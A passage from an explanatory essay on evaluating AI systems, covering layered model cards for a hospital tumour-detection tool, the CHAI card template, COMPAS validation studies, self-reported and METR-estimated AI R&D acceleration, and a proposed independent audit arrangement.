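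### Model cards in layers

Patients, doctors and auditors need different levels of detail. *Could transparent model cards with layered accessible information drive trust and safety* (Gilbert, 2025) argues that model cards and "nutrition labels" for health AI should link to deeper layers of detailed, open information. It also recommends that they fit in with regulation and that developers test them on users. Testing matters because people can rate two formats as equally useful when they understand one far better than the other, as the experiments with word problems found.

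For the hospital's tumour system, the top layer could be the two sentences of counts that a patient or doctor would see on the screen. A second layer could give the hospital's managers the four outcomes at several thresholds, for each age group and each make of scanner. A third could give auditors a file with one row per case, showing the score, the true outcome, the date of the scan and the length of follow-up. Auditors should be able to reproduce every figure in the upper layers from this file. The hospital usually couldn't publish the file because of patient privacy, but it could let auditors use it under a confidentiality agreement.

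Existing cards do not guarantee any of this. *Applied Model Card Template Only* (2024), from an industry group, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), has sections for usefulness, fairness and safety, and asks for the goal of the metrics in each. Developers choose the metrics themselves, so two of them could fill in every field and their products could still be impossible to compare. In Healthcare IT News' *CHAI launches open-source healthcare AI nutrition label model card*, CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, says that parts of the card go beyond the federal rule on health records software and calls it a starting point for conversations between customers and vendors. The card is probably more useful as a list of questions to ask than as evidence that a product is good.

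A card also needs a date and a version number. A hospital that installs an update in March should not rely on a card describing the previous year's tests, even if the product's name is the same.

### Who should do the measuring

Developers usually know their systems best, but they also benefit from good results. A 2013 review of 19 tools for predicting reoffending, cited by ProPublica, found that most had been examined in only one or two US studies, often by the tool's developers. In Northpointe's study of its own tool, COMPAS, defendants with high scores reoffended at 5.6 times the rate of those with low scores. In Broward County the figure was 3.5. The two studies covered different defendants, so the gap doesn't show that Northpointe exaggerated, but a county official would have been wrong to expect the company's result locally.

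The companies building the most advanced AI systems measure much of their own progress too. Anthropic says its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI points out that this measure relies partly on ratings that Claude generated. The measure also counts a task as led by Claude when the model does most of the work under human supervision, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's success rate for unaided work.

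METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This outside estimate is better evidence than a company's own, but Anthropic redacted much of the material that METR had found most informative, so other researchers cannot fully check the conclusion.

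Evaluators can test released models themselves instead of depending on company records, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) did for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. But this covers only models the public can use, and the researchers warn in the report's full title that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Outsiders also make mistakes. ProPublica had no stake in selling COMPAS, but it made an error with the cutoff date in a data set that many researchers then reused. Barenstein could correct the error because ProPublica had published its data. An independent auditor should therefore let at least one other qualified group see the underlying cases.

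In one workable arrangement, the developer would give the hospital a fixed version of the system, set at a stated threshold, and the hospital would run it on its own recent patients. An outside auditor would choose which all-clears to re-examine and compare them with the true outcomes. The developer should not see those cases beforehand, because it could then adjust the system to do well on them.
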